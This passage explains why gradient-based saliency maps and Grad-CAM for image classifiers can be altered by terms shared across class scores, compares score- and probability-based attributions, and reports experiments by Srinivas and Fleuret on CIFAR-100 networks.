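Since g can be any function, the right choice of g can produce any saliency map. Suppose two classes have the scores S_a = 3x1 − x2 and S_b = 4x1, and we add g = 10x2 to both. The gradient for class a changes from (3, −1) to (3, 9), so the second pixel becomes the brighter one, but every prediction stays the same. Class images have the same problem because the search for them follows this gradient.

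In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) modified VGG-19 by adding the same term to every class's pre-softmax score. The term depends only on the top-left corner of the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores then highlighted the top-left corner of the photograph, whether the chosen class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to the term is therefore zero.

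### What this means for the 2013 choice of scores

Simonyan and colleagues chose scores to limit the influence of rival classes. Rearranging the softmax formula shows what else a score contains:

S_c = log P_c + log Σ_j exp(S_j)

The predictions determine the first term. The second term is the same for every class, and any function g added to every class score becomes part of it. The saliency map introduced in 2013 shows the gradient of their sum.

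For a confident prediction, the second term, which the network's predictions do not determine, can account for nearly all of the map. With the classes a and b above, the gradient of log P_a is P_b · (−1, −1). If the network gives class b a probability of 0.001, that gradient is (−0.001, −0.001), while the gradient of the score S_a is (3, −1).

A map of the difference between two scores avoids the problem, because g cancels. For S_a − S_b the gradient is (−1, −1), whatever g is. Such a map explains why the network preferred a to b, so the user has to name a rival class. Grad-CAM computed from a probability makes this comparison with every rival at once. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that, before the final ReLU, it equals

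E_c(probability) = P_c · Σ_k P_k · (E_c − E_k)

where E_c and E_k are the Grad-CAM maps computed from the scores of classes c and k. Anything common to all the maps disappears.

The advice on whether to use scores or probabilities is inconsistent. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but make an exception for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability can be close to zero. They expect integrated gradients to be more robust with probabilities, since it also collects gradients from images where the network is less certain. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the opposite: Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities, integration-based methods did better with scores, and results for other gradient-based methods fluctuated. The two recommendations serve different purposes, because the benchmark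 measured performance on given models, not resistance to a shared term.

Using probabilities also doesn't remove the problem of curvature. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency wave, ε·sin(mx), to the training loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 1. Two networks' probability gradients are therefore guaranteed to agree at an image only if the networks give exactly the same probabilities around it, not just similar ones.

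### Gradients with respect to weights

One can also rewrite a network so that its scores, not just its probabilities, stay the same for every image. In the two-pixel example, the term 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) can be rewritten as 1·ReLU(2x1 − 2x2). At (3, 1), this change raises the derivative with respect to the outer weight from 2 to 4 and lowers the derivative with respect to the inner weight on x1 from 6 to 3. The derivatives with respect to the pixels remain 2 and −2.

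*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examined transformers rewritten so that their gradients changed but their predictions did not. Engineers often rank a model's components by the size of their weight gradients to decide which to remove. In 66 tests, typically only one of the three highest-ranked components was still in the top three after the rewriting. Two versions of one model made identical predictions, but removing the components chosen by this ranking left one with an accuracy of 50.92% and the other with 94.84%.

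These results don't count against saliency maps. Kim states that the input gradient depends only on the function, so no rewriting of this kind changes it. A shared term can alter a saliency map only because it changes the scores.

Retraining can change the scores too. Heo and colleagues (2019) and Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, found that retrained models can keep their accuracy while producing misleading maps. As a defence, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of a map along directions in which real data vary, because training does little to determine the rest.

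### Do trained networks use this freedom?

A natural objection to the shared-term argument is that nobody adds arbitrary functions to an ordinary classifier, and its gradient maps often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret accept that this needs explaining. They suggest that a classifier also incidentally learns roughly what photographs of each class look like. If exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to the probability of image x within class c, then the gradient of S_c points towards images more typical of the class.

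They tested this by training versions of an 18-layer ResNet on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. One version had an added penalty that brought the implied probabilities closer to the real distribution of images, and another had a penalty that pushed them away. A third had a penalty on the size of the gradient. They then made class images by gradient ascent and measured how often an independently trained network recognised the intended class:

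| Training | Accuracy | Class images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Closer to the image distribution | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Further from the image distribution | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on gradient size | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They were noisiest for the network trained away from the image distribution and clearest for the last network and the one trained towards the distribution. The network with the noisiest maps was more accurate than one of the two with the clearest maps, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily produce clearer maps.

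These results partly support the reply. The ordinary network's gradients contain information about the classes, and a network with an arbitrary shared term would not produce recognisable class images 59% of the time. But the match is poor, because the ordinary network implied that noisy pictures were more probable than real ones. The gradients also reflect what makes an image typical, which may not be what decides the label. A map for "husky" could highlight the whole dog because dogs are typical of husky photographs, even if only the ears separate a husky from a similar breed.

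Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the pictures. Gradients from the two networks with the clearest maps identified these unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, so a map's score on this test probably depends at least as much on how well it locates objects in photographs as on how well it reflects the network being examined.

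They advise against using gradients of class scores for interpretation. For people who use them anyway, they recommend networks trained with one of the two helpful penalties. They do not explain why penalising gradient size works so well, or why ordinary training produces any match with real images.
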